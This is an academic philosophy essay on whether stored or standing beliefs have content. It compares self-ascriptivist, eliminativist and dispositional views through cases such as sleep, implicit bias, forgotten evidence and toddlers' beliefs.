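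Mendelovici's reason for trusting judgements about cases is less helpful here. She thinks that we often make these judgements by imagining the case from the inside, which brings out the same dispositions that give us our derived contents. But nobody can imagine dreamless sleep from the inside. When Ana says that she believes things while she is asleep, she is presumably picturing a sleeper from the outside, or reporting what she believes now that she is awake. Mendelovici also allows for judgements that merely agree with what we would find from the inside, but there is nothing to find from the inside of dreamless sleep.

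Debunking can weaken the claim that a sleeper's belief must have content, but it gives no reason to think that the belief lacks content, since the belief could have content even if the debunking explanation doesn't mention it.

### From attentive thought to irreversible coma

We can compare the views by following Ana through five conditions. She first thinks carefully about where the tower is, and is then distracted by the potatoes. Later she is in dreamless sleep, and then under general anaesthesia. In another version of the story, she is finally in a coma from which she will never wake. The table includes the view Price rejected, that people believe something only while they are thinking of it.

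| View | Attentive thought | Distraction | Dreamless sleep | General anaesthesia | Irreversible coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing requires thinking of the matter | Belief with content | No belief | No belief | No belief | No belief |
| Strawson | Contentful thought; belief without content | Belief without content | Belief without content | Belief without content | No belief if the disposition has gone |
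| Mendelovici | Intentional thought; belief with derived representation | Belief with derived representation | The same, if she keeps the disposition to self-ascribe | The same, on the same condition | No belief if the disposition has gone |
| Searle | Thought with original content; belief with derived content | Belief with derived content | Belief with derived content | Belief with derived content | Depends on what counts as potentially conscious |
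| Kriegel | Thought with original content; belief with the content an ideal interpreter would ascribe | Belief with that derived content | Belief with that derived content | Belief with that derived content | Depends on what the interpreter would ascribe |
| Fodor | Thought and belief with content | Belief with content | Belief with content | Belief with content | Content may survive; belief doubtful if it has lost its role |
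| Voltolini | Mental, intentional thought; intentional belief that is not mental | Intentional belief that is not mental | Intentional belief that is not mental | Intentional belief that is not mental | The same, if the state survives |

The first view is the only one on which Ana is without her belief when she is asleep, and on that view she already loses it as soon as she turns to the potatoes. She still has the belief on all the other views, so sleep is a poor way of choosing between them.

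Armstrong described a distracted driver who "comes to" after many miles and realises that he has been changing gear and keeping to the road without being conscious of it. Stoljar points out that the driver was presumably aware of the road but not attending to it. If so, he resembles Ana at the sink more than Ana asleep, and we cannot use the example to learn whether beliefs can guide a person who has no experience at all.

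Anaesthesia is a better test than sleep of the claim that Ana keeps her dispositions. A loud enough question will wake a sleeper but not a patient in the middle of an operation. If the disposition were simply a readiness to respond to questions, Ana would still have it in sleep but perhaps not during surgery. Yet when the drug wears off, she does not have to relearn where the tower is. It seems arbitrary to say that she had this belief while asleep but not during surgery, merely because she was harder to wake. Mendelovici and Searle can avoid saying so, because they consider what Ana would think if she were conscious, however hard she is to wake.

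Patients may lose some beliefs entirely during an operation. Certain sedatives prevent people from remembering what happened shortly after they took them. Suppose Ana has taken one, and a nurse tells her that the surgeon's name is Park. Ana believes it, but the drug stops the memory from lasting, so she may have lost the belief by the time she is unconscious. In that case, unconsciousness isn't masking the belief, since she would lack it even if she woke at once.

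An irreversible coma can be like either of these cases. Suppose first that the injury has destroyed the parts of Ana's brain that let her say where the tower is. She has then lost the disposition, so Strawson and Mendelovici can both say that she has lost the belief. Fodor can say so too, if the injury has destroyed her inner sentence about the tower.

Suppose that the injury has spared her memory but permanently damaged whatever keeps people awake. If a surgeon could repair this damage, Ana would wake up and say that the tower is in Paris. So perhaps she still has the disposition, just as a glass would still be fragile inside packing that nobody could ever remove. Or perhaps someone who can never again have a conscious thought is no longer disposed to have any. Intuition doesn't clearly favor either view. The meaning of "irreversible" also matters, because an injury that no doctor can repair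 today may be repairable in fifty years, and it would be odd if medical progress alone settled whether Ana has beliefs now.

Self-ascriptivism is no worse off than its rivals on this point. Searle has to decide whether a belief that nothing will ever make conscious is still potentially conscious, and Fodor has to decide whether an inner sentence is still in Ana's belief box if it can no longer affect anything she does.

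### Being wrong while asleep

Strawson and Mendelovici both use dispositions to explain the bare claim that people keep their beliefs when they fall asleep. They can also accommodate Stratman's switch, because the belief and the conscious thought can be different states. Two narrower versions of the objection are harder to answer.

A sleeper's beliefs can become false. Suppose Ana goes to bed believing that her train will leave at eight, and the railway company cancels it at three in the morning. Mendelovici can say that Ana derivatively represents that the train will leave at eight, and that this is now false. Strawson has to say that Ana is disposed to have a thought that would be false. This kind of paraphrase seems to be available whenever the ordinary description is true, so he may be able to describe every such case. But the false thought is one Ana might never have, since her friend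 could wake her with the news, and we would normally say that she was already mistaken at three o'clock.

This counts against plain eliminativism, though not decisively. Strawson can reply that we call sleepers "mistaken" only in the sense that we call a sleeping dog "dangerous", because of what they are apt to do. He would then need a similar account of what it is for a sleeper to know something or have good reasons for believing it.

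The other version is more awkward for self-ascriptivism. Mendelovici says that beliefs represent in the sense that captures our perspective on the world, or how things seem to us. In dreamless sleep, nothing seems any way to Ana. She lacks the kind of perspective a conscious person has, so it is hard to see what her belief could capture.

Mendelovici might answer that a person's perspective includes whatever she would stand by if she thought about it. That is a reasonable use of the word, and it lets sleepers have perspectives. But Ana would also stand by the judgement that the tower is in Paris, without thinking about herself or her beliefs. If a perspective can consist in dispositions she is not exercising, it seems to include Searle's disposition to judge as much as Mendelovici's disposition to self-ascribe.

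## Errors about one's own beliefs, and creatures that cannot self-ascribe

If Ana believes whatever she would ascribe to herself on reflection, then once she has reflected enough, she cannot be wrong about what she believes. Yet people seem to make this sort of mistake. A father may sincerely say that he thinks his daughter is a safe driver, and then find an excuse every time she offers him a lift. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward objects that self-ascriptivism rules out such mistakes. It also makes people infallible about what their thoughts mean, so after enough reflection Ana could not be wrong about what she means by "bachelor".

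The view leaves room for some errors. Ana might answer too quickly, or misremember what she used to believe. The father's case depends on what counts as reflection. If it can include noticing his excuses, he may admit that he doesn't think his daughter is safe, and self-ascriptivism then implies that he doesn't believe it. If it only includes asking himself what he thinks, he will keep saying that she is safe, and the view implies that he believes it. Mendelovici does not specify how much reflection is enough, but she could not define it as however much the person needs to get the right answer, because that would presuppose a right answer that did not depend on what the person would ascribe to herself.

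Woodward thinks there is such an answer. He says that whether infallibility is a problem depends on whether anything in the mind outside consciousness could make a self-ascription false. He thinks something could, because stored beliefs seem to affect what people hear and what they laugh at, regardless of what those people would say about themselves.

### Missing speech sounds

His first example is phoneme restoration, in which people hear a speech sound that is missing from a recording. Warren (1970) reported the original experiment in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*. He recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city". He cut out the first "s" in "legislatures", along with parts of the neighbouring sounds, and put a cough in the 120-millisecond gap. Twenty psychology students listened through headphones. They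 knew they would hear a cough and would have to mark its position on a typed copy of the sentence and say whether it had completely replaced any sounds.

Nineteen of the twenty listeners said no speech sound was missing, and the other picked the wrong sound. Nobody put the cough in the right place, and half put it outside the word. A second group of twenty heard a tone instead of a cough, with similar results. Staff and graduate students who knew about the missing "s" still heard it as distinctly as the sounds that were really there. But when a gap was silent, listeners noticed it and could say where it was.

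So listeners supply missing sounds without realising it, but this experiment does not show that they draw on beliefs about the world. No other sound would have made an English word, so listeners only needed to know the word "legislatures". The sentences that Woodward quotes, about an "–eel" on an axle or an orange, would be better evidence, because listeners have to use the rest of the sentence to choose between "wheel" and "peel". He cites Warren's paper for them, but they do not appear in it. It does describe a similar unpublished study by Gary Sherman, in which a cough came just before "–ite". When the rest of the sentence called for something that snarling dogs do, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight".

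Warren and Sherman (1974), in *Phonemic restorations based on subsequent context*, tested sentences in which the information needed to identify a missing sound came after the gap. They had a speaker mispronounce each sound before they removed it, so that the neighbouring sounds would contain no clues to it. The missing sound was a "v" in a sentence about people waiting for the "deli–ery" of a television, and a "b" in one about people waiting for the "deli–eration" of a jury. Listeners still seemed to hear the missing sounds, but here too the rest of the word was enough to identify which sound was missing.

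*Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* (Leonard, Baud et al., 2016) reports evidence that listeners do not just guess the word afterwards. Patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures listened to recordings in which noise replaced the sound that distinguishes "faster" from "factor". When a patient heard "faster", the auditory cortex responded to the noise within a fraction of a second, much as it responded to a real "s". Activity in the left frontal cortex before the noise predicted which word the patient would report.

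Leonard and colleagues could not tell whether this earlier activity concerned words, meanings or something else. In the trials without a sentence, patients heard whichever of the two words they had heard previously about 76 per cent of the time, which suggests that recent exposure influences what they hear. In *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, Srinivasan, O'Neill and Patro (2026) played interrupted speech to 25 young adults and found that filling the gaps with noise helped them identify words in all five sets of recordings, though by different amounts. One set contained sentences such as "Bob bought three blue cards", with each word drawn at random from a short list, so the listeners' beliefs about Bob could not have helped them identify the words.

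Phoneme restoration therefore draws on different kinds of stored information, not all of which are beliefs. According to Rakoczy (2012), beliefs combine in reasoning across different subjects, and people can normally become conscious of them. The rules of grammar that people follow but cannot state meet neither condition, and the same is probably true of much of what a listener knows about English sounds. But the knowledge that axles have wheels meets both conditions, which is why Woodward needs the "wheel" example rather than "legislatures".

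### Getting a joke

A man walks into a library and asks for fish and chips. The librarian tells him that this is a library, so he apologises and asks again in a whisper. People who get the joke laugh at once, without first thinking that one has to be quiet in a library and then that the man has misunderstood the complaint. Woodward points out that anyone who has to recall the relevant facts and infer that a joke is funny did not really get it.

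Jokes are better evidence for his purpose than missing sounds are. A learned link between the words "wheel" and "axle" might explain what people hear, but a link of that kind could hardly explain why the whisper is funny. To get the joke, the listener has to combine several things she knows about libraries, food and complaints, faster than she could think them through.

Woodward concludes that beliefs have unconscious effects because of their contents, and that even a reflective person could therefore ascribe the wrong beliefs to herself. His examples do not quite show that such a mistake is possible, because it requires what a person has stored to differ from what she would ascribe to herself. Anyone who laughs at the library joke would also agree that people have to be quiet in libraries, so in her case the two match.

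They could differ under his own theory that conscious thought "programs" the brain with structures that encode its contents. He applies this theory to concepts as well as beliefs. When he recognises his friend Susanna, he smiles and waves without recalling her name or their past meetings. He thinks he has something like a mental file on her, which he built by consciously linking these pieces of information. If he said he had recognised her as his friend Krista, he would be wrong, because he had opened Susanna's file. Similarly, Ana would be wrong about her beliefs if she sincerely reported one thing and her brain had stored another.

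### Mendelovici's reply

Mendelovici accepts that a sufficiently reflective person cannot misattribute a content to herself, but denies that this is an objection. In her view, Woodward wrongly expects derived content to explain the unconscious processes by which people understand speech or get jokes. She thinks tracking relations and functional roles explain most of these processes. A stored state can carry information about axles and help produce the experience of hearing "wheel" without having any content in her sense. She adds that in a few cases the process may involve experiences that the person is unaware of, and these would have genuine content.

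She also argues that no account of derived content could do this. A state has derived content only if it is connected with consciousness in some particular way, but it can produce its effects without that connection. This is a good point, and it applies to Woodward's theory too. Suppose a freak accident gives Ben, who has never thought about axles, a neural structure exactly like the one Ana acquired by thinking about them. Ben will now hear "wheel" just as she does. If only Ana's structure has content, the content makes no difference to what either of them hears. If Ben's has content as well, Woodward has to explain where it came from, since no conscious thought produced it.

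However, Woodward can give up the claim about what content explains and still press his objection, because he needs only some fact about what Ana believes that does not depend on what she would say. Mendelovici agrees that people have lasting inner states that guide what they do, and her view allows these states to conflict with what people say about themselves. So she and Woodward could agree about everything going on in the father who avoids his daughter's car, and disagree only about whether he is wrong about his beliefs. On her account, if he would stand by his answer, he is right about his beliefs but wrong about whatever explains why he keeps taking the bus.

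### Avowing equality and acting otherwise

In 1998, Christopher Peacocke described someone who judges that foreign degrees are of the same standard as those from her own country, but does not act on that judgment when she hires people. Similar cases are a problem for self-ascriptivism, though Peacocke was not discussing it. Suppose a manager says that women are as able as men, and would still say so after any amount of thought, but regularly passes women over for promotion. Many people would say that he does not really believe women are as able as men, and that he believes they are less able. Self-ascriptivism implies that he does believe they are as able, and does not believe they are less able.

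Behaviour is not always a good guide to belief, though. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that she is in no danger, but still trembles, sweats and hurries across. It also discusses white Americans who profess racial equality but discriminate unconsciously. It seems natural to say that the visitor believes the bridge is safe and is frightened anyway. Her fear does not lead her to conclude that the engineers lied, or to warn other people to stay off. The manager's bias does affect his reasoning. On learning that a candidate is a woman, he may conclude that she will need more supervision, and then that the project should go to someone else. His bias looks like a belief by Rakoczy's first test but fails the second, because he cannot bring it to mind as something he thinks.

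Schwitzgebel could treat the manager as an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say either that he believes in equality or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, and points out that people who deceive themselves may feel that they agree with something they do not wholly believe. He does allow that people can have an excuse for not showing a belief. A man who won't admit to having beer in his fridge, because he is too stingy to share it, still believes it is there, since he would act on the belief in other circumstances. The manager has no such excuse if he undervalues women year after year and in all sorts of situations.

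Mendelovici says the bias is not a belief, because the manager neither experiences the content that women are less able nor ascribes it to himself. But he could have all three belief-like states that she distinguishes from beliefs. He has a trait-belief if he is disposed to act, think and feel as if women were less able. He has an internal-state-belief if something in his brain plays the functional role of that belief. He has a folk-psychological-belief if interpreting him as having that belief helps his colleagues predict whom he will promote.

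None of the three requires him to represent anything. Mendelovici suggests that trait-belief may be the best way to understand implicit bias. She adds that we have less control over such states than over our beliefs, and that they are harder to discover by reflection alone. This fits the manager well, whose colleagues probably know about his bias before he does.

Her view doesn't excuse him either. She says that people are responsible for their actions and patterns of thought as well as their beliefs, and that someone in a position to know he has a bias is responsible for improving himself. But this weakens one of her arguments for self-ascriptivism, which is that if people could have beliefs they did not recognise as their own, we might blame them for these beliefs. If we can blame the manager over a trait-belief he doesn't recognise, it is not clear why blaming him over an unrecognised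 belief would be worse. Perhaps he is to blame only for failing to deal with his bias, and not for having it, but one could say the same about a belief.

Mendelovici's view has more difficulty preserving the idea that the manager is mistaken about women and contradicts himself, because a bias without content cannot be false or contradict what he avows. Mendelovici can say that he acts as if something false were true, and that many of his conscious judgements are false, such as the judgement that one candidate is weaker than another. This covers most of what he gets wrong, but it leaves out the general mistake behind these judgements, which anyone arguing with him would want to correct.

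*Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) draws a distinction that might help with the contradiction. Someone's desire to smoke a cigarette may be an urge or a commitment, meaning something she thinks she ought to do, and "belief" is ambiguous in a similar way. If beliefs in Mendelovici's sense are commitments, then the manager has committed himself to equality and fails to live up to it. His belief and his bias conflict even if the bias has no content. It would also be less surprising that reflective people are seldom wrong about their beliefs, because people plausibly know what they have committed themselves to. But Mendelovici does not describe beliefs as commitments, and a disposition to accept that one has a belief does not obviously commit one to anything.

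### Tom's keys

The manager would stand by what he says however long he thought about it. In Schiller's example, Tom has left his keys on the exercise bike and is walking to his office, as he always does after the gym. Unlike the manager, he would change his mind as soon as anyone asked about the keys. Schiller concludes that Tom believes his keys are in his pocket, even though Tom is disposed to judge that they are not.

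One reply is that Tom believes nothing about his keys and is acting out of habit. Schiller answers by adding details outside Tom's routine. Tom decides to use the side door, which needs a key, instead of the front door, which doesn't. He thinks about getting something from his car, whose key is on the same ring. He plans to have a copy of the office key made later, because his office manager has asked for one. All of this makes sense if he thinks he has his keys, and habit does not explain it.

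Schiller also argues that if Tom had picked up his keys, we would readily say that he believed he had them, yet nothing in his psychology would be different. This is less convincing, because Tom can realise where his keys are only because he has some memory of leaving them there, and he would not have this memory if he had picked them up. But the side door and the other details are enough to support the argument.

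Another reply is that Tom has a merely belief-like state, such as what Tamar Gendler calls an alief. Schiller points out that philosophers usually introduce such states for people who sincerely endorse one thing while acting on another. Until someone asks him, Tom does not endorse the claim that his keys are at the gym.

Schiller aimed this example at Searle and others who explain a belief's content by a disposition to judge, but it also counts against self-ascriptivism. If the question came up, Tom would not accept that he believes his keys are in his pocket, nor would he accept the content as his own, so he meets neither the stricter definition nor the looser one. The example may be a bigger problem for self-ascriptivism than for Searle's view. Schiller allows that "considering" a proposition can mean just having the thought occur to you, so Searle could appeal to Tom's first reaction,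 in case he briefly thinks "yes" before he remembers the gym. Mendelovici requires sufficient reflection, and the more Tom reflects, the more likely he is to remember.

A self-ascriptivist might use another point that Schiller mentions. Once Tom realised his mistake, he would probably say, "I thought I had them on me!", so he is disposed to ascribe the belief to himself in the past tense. The self-ascriptivist might then propose that someone believes something now if she would later accept that she believed it now. This gives the right result about Tom, but it makes people infallible about their past beliefs, which they often get wrong. After an election, for example, people may be sure that they expected the result all along, and this definition would make them right. It is also hard to see how a remark that Tom has not yet made, and may never make, could give him the belief that now leads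 him to the side door. If he does make it, he seems to be reporting a belief that he had anyway.

Without that amendment, Mendelovici has to say that Tom has only the three belief-like states. This is a bigger problem for her view than the manager case was. People disagree about whether an implicit bias is a belief, but hardly anyone would deny that Tom thought he had his keys, and Tom himself would say that he thought so.

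### Toddlers and dogs

Tom can at least ascribe beliefs to himself, but a two-year-old who goes straight to the cupboard where the biscuits are may not be able to. According to *Inside Loops* (2007), young children are finely attuned to what other people's minds are about but generally unaware of what their own are about. One reason to think so is that introspection and autobiographical memory are absent in early childhood. By some estimates, children begin to ascribe false beliefs to other people at three or four and to themselves at four or five, and even at six they often cannot say what they were thinking a moment ago. A child may be able to agree that she thinks something before she understands that she could be wrong, but agreeing still requires some idea of thinking.

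Some experiments seem to show that infants keep track of other people's false beliefs, but this would not show that infants have the concept of belief. *Minimal theory of mind* describes a simpler ability that could explain how infants, chimpanzees and scrub-jays pass many of these tests without representing beliefs as beliefs.

On the stricter definition, Ana has a standing belief only if she would accept that she has a state with a certain content. A two-year-old who knows where the biscuits are and what the dog is called would then have no beliefs about either. A few years later she would acquire thousands of beliefs in a short time, without learning anything new about biscuits or the dog. Saying that she would accept these beliefs after sufficient reflection would not help if the reflection had to include two years of growing up, because growing up would give her the disposition to accept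 them rather than reveal one she already had.

The problem also affects conscious beliefs. In her later paper, Mendelovici requires that a belief's content be entirely or largely derived, which is how she distinguishes beliefs from sensory states. Suppose a dog vividly pictures its owner coming through the door. If the dog cannot ascribe anything to itself, it has no derived content, so its expectation is not a belief even while the dog is conscious of it.

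Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that animals have no beliefs, roughly because having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Starzak and Newen reject his argument and suggest that we should not think of beliefs primarily as propositional. Their view would make it easier to credit a dog with beliefs, but Mendelovici cannot adopt it without changing her definition, on which every belief represents a proposition.

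Mendelovici can instead say that dogs and toddlers have the three belief-like states. These states do not require consciousness, and she allows that insects and artificial intelligences may have them. She can therefore use them to explain why the child goes to the cupboard. But Ana goes to her own cupboard for much the same reasons, so the same explanation should work for her. This makes it tempting to use the word "belief" for what Ana and the child have in common, rather than for something extra that Ana has and that plays no part in her going to the cupboard.

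On the looser definition, a creature has a standing belief if it would accept the content as its own when the content came to mind. Lynne Rudder Baker, whom Mendelovici discusses, distinguished a weak and a strong kind of first-person perspective. Any sentient creature has the weak kind, because it is at the centre of its own experiences. The strong kind also requires self-consciousness, so that the creature can think about itself as itself and recognise its thoughts as its own. The stricter definition seems to require the strong kind, but the weak kind might be enough for the looser one.

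Suppose a dog hears a tin opener and consciously represents that there is food in the kitchen. Mendelovici thinks that a creature accepts a proposition by default when it represents it, and that merely entertaining the proposition takes something more. If so, the dog accepts that there is food in the kitchen just by representing it. The dog also accepts this content as its own, in the thin sense that it cannot disown it. So dogs and toddlers could have standing beliefs if they can represent propositions in experience and Mendelovici drops the requirement that a creature must be able to ascribe contents to itself.

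The table compares the two definitions with Searle's appeal to dispositions to judge and with Schwitzgebel's wider set of dispositions.

| Case | Stricter self-ascription | Looser self-ascription | Disposition to judge | Wide set of dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager believes that women are as able as men | Yes | Yes | Yes | In between |
| The manager believes that women are less able | No | No | No | In between |
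| Tom believes that his keys are in his pocket | No | No | No | Largely, until someone asks |
| The toddler believes that the biscuits are in the cupboard | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Largely |
| The dog believes that there is food in the kitchen | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Largely |

The looser definition and the disposition to judge give the same result in every row. They could differ only for creatures that can disown their thoughts, like the driver with intrusive desires. A dog can't disown its thoughts, so for a dog, accepting a thought as its own is the same as accepting it, and Mendelovici would be explaining the dog's beliefs just as Searle does. If she keeps the stricter definition, her comparison with stop signs still applies, because people do ascribe contents to themselves. But she then has to say that a child without the concept of belief has no beliefs.

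## Knowledge, justification and action without contentful stored beliefs

Epistemologists have their own reasons for wanting standing beliefs. People know a great deal that they are not thinking about, and Moon argues in *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep* that this is literally knowledge. Someone who says that a door sensor "knows" we walked past will probably say no if we ask whether it really knows, but he will probably still say that Fred really knows his own name while fast asleep. Many epistemologists think that knowledge requires justified belief, so they conclude that Fred has justified beliefs in his sleep.

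Standing beliefs also seem to support our conclusions. In an example from Smithies's *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, you see that the streets are wet and infer that it has been raining. You are justified only because of what you already believe about how streets get wet, and you could not bring all of that to mind while drawing the conclusion.

### Ichabod's forgotten evidence

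While Ana peels potatoes, she is surely justified in believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it is hard to say what justifies her. This is the problem of stored beliefs, and it is hardest for internalists, who hold that a person's mental life alone determines what she is justified in believing. Internalism is attractive because someone who had exactly your experiences, but was deceived about everything by a demon, would seem as reasonable as you are.

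Frise discusses an objection that Alvin Goldman published in 2011. Ichabod once had excellent evidence for something. Ten years later he has forgotten the evidence and found no more, but he still affirms the claim without hesitation whenever he thinks of it. At noon today he is not thinking of it. Goldman's argument is then:

1. At noon, Ichabod's stored belief is justified.
2. If internalism is true, the belief is not justified at noon, because nothing in his mind supports it.
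3. Therefore, internalism is false.

Externalists, who allow facts outside a person's mental life to affect justification, can say that memory preserves a belief's justification along with the belief. The main kinds of internalism rule this out. Suppose Ichabod has a twin who got the same belief from a horoscope and has forgotten his source too. If the twins are now mentally alike, an internalist has to count their beliefs as equally justified. That seems right as a judgment about what each should think now, but wrong as a judgment about whether each acquired the belief properly.

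Eliminativists about content face the problem too. If Ichabod's belief has no content at noon, his mind contains even less that could justify it, and it is not obvious what there is to justify.

### Frise's two solutions

Frise argues that internalists can escape the argument whichever of the two main theories of belief is true, and he does not choose between them. If believing something requires a stored representation of it, as Fodor thought, then we have no stored beliefs and the first premise is false. If believing is having certain dispositions, there is no good reason to accept the second premise.

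The first solution relies on psychology. According to Frise, psychologists almost universally reject the common picture of memory as a storehouse. Memory keeps the gist of what we take in and adjusts it to fit what is already there. What we later recall also depends on the question that prompts us and on what we have been thinking about. For example, people who study a list of related words often "remember" a word that names the theme but was not on the list. So what is stored seldom matches what we later think.

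Frise adds that even a matching representation would not be in the "belief box". Someone who imagined beer in the fridge may store much the same thing as someone who saw it there. The mind works out only on retrieval whether the item came from experience, using clues such as the amount of detail. Whether the person endorses the item depends on the result.

This gives less support to eliminativism about content than one might expect. Frise thinks that memory stores fragments of our beliefs' contents, or other representations from which we rebuild them. He denies that we store beliefs but not that what we store has content.

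The argument also works better for remembered scenes than for simple facts. If Ana heard a long story about Gustave Eiffel and kept only the gist, that his tower is in Paris, memory changed the story but may have kept the belief. Frise allows that some well-memorised facts may survive unchanged, but thinks it would be odder to have stored beliefs about only those facts than to have none. Having only those beliefs does not seem so odd, since we remember some things much better than others.

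To soften his conclusion, Frise describes a derivative sense in which we still have stored beliefs. Ana believes something in this sense if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to believe that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her latest attitude to it was anything other than belief. This excludes a train passenger who has just woken and not yet opened his eyes, since he is disposed to form beliefs about the landscape but not to think he already had them. The second condition resembles self-ascription, and it would keep the answer to 17 times 24 from counting as something Ana believed before she worked it out. Frise does not suggest that this condition gives anything a content.

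His other solution is simpler. Ichabod presumably affirms the claim because he seems to remember it, or because it feels familiar. So even at noon he is disposed to have a reason to affirm it. Dispositions like this are mental, so an internalist can say they justify his belief. Strawson could say the same, since he thinks beliefs are dispositions.

### Tim's nap

Moon objects to appealing to dispositions in this way. In his example, a student named Tim hears for the first time the law of noncontradiction, that no claim is true together with its denial. Tim sees that it is true, is worn out by the excitement, and falls into a dreamless sleep. While asleep, he still knows the law, but it is hard to find any evidence he has for it. Moon (2012) concludes that people can know something without believing it on the basis of evidence at the time. McCain (2015) replies in *No Knowledge without Evidence*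 that the case is not a genuine counterexample.

Moon's later paper uses Tim to show that four claims, all popular among philosophers who think justification depends on evidence, cannot all be true:

- A justified belief is based on the believer's evidence.
- Only a person's mental states at a given time can justify her in believing something at that time.
- All evidence ultimately consists of experience.
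- People have justified beliefs during dreamless sleep.

If Tim's belief is justified at two o'clock, he must have evidence for it then. That evidence must ultimately be an experience, but he is having none, and the experience he had before his nap is in the past.

Frise's second solution amounts to giving up the third claim, so that a disposition to have an experience can also be basic evidence. Moon objects that, on many views, a belief is based on evidence only if the evidence causes or sustains it, and Tim's disposition to find the law obvious does not seem to do that. Moon also thinks that evidence needs content. A conscious memory of Sally at the party can be evidence that she was there, but a disposition to have that memory is not about Sally or anything else.

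Strawson agrees that dispositions have no content. But if Moon is right about evidence, and Ana's belief about the tower is only a disposition, that belief cannot be evidence for anything else she believes. A plain eliminativist must say either that something without content can be evidence, or that Ana's evidence includes only what she is conscious of. The second option would leave her with very little evidence when she sees wet streets.

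The eliminativist might do better to give up the second claim and let past experiences justify present beliefs. When Tim first saw that the law was true, he had a thought with content in the fullest sense, and perhaps that thought still justifies his belief. Moon expects many evidentialists to object that Tim can no longer access the past experience. This view would also allow Ichabod and his twin to differ in justification, which many internalists want to avoid.

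### Smithies on what makes a state answerable to reason

Declan Smithies thinks that justification depends on consciousness in roughly the way content does on the phenomenal intentionality theory. He argues that the unconscious information people have in blindsight does not justify the correct guesses they make with it. He thinks this would be true even if they could use the information freely in reasoning.

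But he cannot say that only conscious states justify, because standing beliefs do too. He is justified in believing that Henry VIII had six wives, even though he may have forgotten how he learned it. He denies that a disposition for this to *seem* true could justify the belief, since he has that disposition only because he has the belief. He suggests that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it, unless she has reason to doubt it.

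Smithies then has to explain why beliefs can justify when other unconscious states cannot. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a Brains Blog post summarising part of his 2019 book, he says that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one considers it. The unconscious rules that let us understand grammar are not dispositions of this kind. A linguist whose theory of grammar conflicts with the rules in her own head is mistaken but not irrational.

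This helps explain how a state that involves no experience can be open to rational criticism. But if beliefs are only dispositions to judge, it is unclear why they can justify when dispositions for things to seem true cannot. Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, also doubts that a disposition to judge is enough for belief. She finds it implausible that someone could believe something, as opposed to wanting or hoping for it, without any tendency to respond to evidence about it.

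Smithies counts standing beliefs as representations, so he is not an eliminativist. But Strawson could borrow part of his account. Suppose Ana is disposed both to judge that her train leaves at eight and to judge that it does not. We can criticise her because the two judgements could not both be true, even if neither disposition has any content. This approach less easily explains how one standing belief can be a reason for something else.

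### Leaving for the school at twenty to three

That difficulty matters for action. Stratman points out that his belief about picking up his daughter at 3:00 guides his actions throughout the day, though he seldom thinks about it. Suppose he turns down a 2:30 meeting and gets his coat at 2:40 without consciously thinking about the school.

Suppose a man who has agreed to collect his daughter sees the clock and reaches for his coat without thinking that he must collect her. If his belief is a disposition to have that thought, he has not exercised it, so it is hard to see how the disposition itself could have moved him. But its basis in his brain could have. Agreeing to collect her changed something in his brain, and that change, together with the sight of the clock, made him act. Mendelovici allows that inner states can do this without representing anything. She adds that describing them with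 propositions may still be helpful, because of what they track or how they interact with conscious states. Similarly, an electrician labels a fuse "kitchen" even though the fuse does not represent the kitchen.

We can still say that the father left because he believed he had to be at the school by three. Owens (2014) argues that when we explain an action by someone's beliefs, we describe her dispositions as a whole rather than particular inner states, and that these explanations can still be causal. So we cannot infer from the father's movements that his standing belief has content.

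We also want to know whether it was *reasonable* for him to leave. Moon describes Connie, who has good reason to believe that a man named Max is dangerous and wants to kill her. She sees him in a shop, thinks she had better get out before he notices her, and leaves. Her beliefs about what he is like never become conscious. Connie* has the same conscious thoughts and also leaves, but has no such beliefs about Max. Only Connie seems to act rationally. Moon offers this as a reason to accept unconscious justified beliefs, although his considered view is that unconscious beliefs do not help to justify conscious ones.

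We can add that a surgeon has wired Connie*'s brain so that the sight of Max makes her think she had better leave. A neural explanation now accounts for both departures equally well, so it cannot by itself show that Connie's was reasonable. Strawson would have to mention other differences between the two women. Connie, unlike Connie*, once had conscious thoughts about Max, based on good evidence, and if someone stopped her at the door, she could say that he wants to kill her.

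This is a fairly good answer, and it fits how we normally find out whether someone had a reason. But it means that Connie's departure is reasonable because of thoughts she used to have or would have if asked. We would ordinarily say she had her reason as she walked out of the shop. Strawson can agree only if something without content can be a reason, which Moon denies.

Mendelovici can say that Connie, as she leaves, derivatively represents that Max wants to kill her, but on Mendelovici's view this content is not what moves Connie. What causes an action is then different from what makes it reasonable. If the father had left at twenty to three only to avoid a colleague, he would still have had a good reason to leave, but he would not have left for that reason. Mendelovici could reply that in ordinary cases a single brain state both moves him and disposes him to ascribe the belief to himself,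 so it is no accident that the cause of his action matches his reason for it.

The case of Tom, who left his keys at the gym, is harder for Mendelovici. He would disown the belief that made it sensible to choose the locked side door, so on her view he represents nothing that could make his choice reasonable.

### Whether derived contents carry any weight

Mendelovici seems to say two different things about how much derived contents matter. In a footnote to *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, she writes that "no theoretical weight is being put on the notion of derived contents". In the main text, however, she says that the contents we carry with us "make us subjects of epistemic and practical rationality", which seems to give derived contents considerable weight.

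The footnote is about indeterminacy, and she goes on to explain that derived contents need not play any role that would require them to be determinate. If that is all she means, the two claims are compatible, provided that rational assessment can sometimes be indeterminate too. Suppose Ana introduces George to a single friend because she believes he is a bachelor. If it is indeterminate whether Ana means "unmarried man" or "man available for marriage", it may also be indeterminate how sensible the introduction was. Most assessments will be unaffected. For example, it would be irrational for Stratman to plan to collect his daughter at three and stay at his desk until four, however he spells out "three o'clock".

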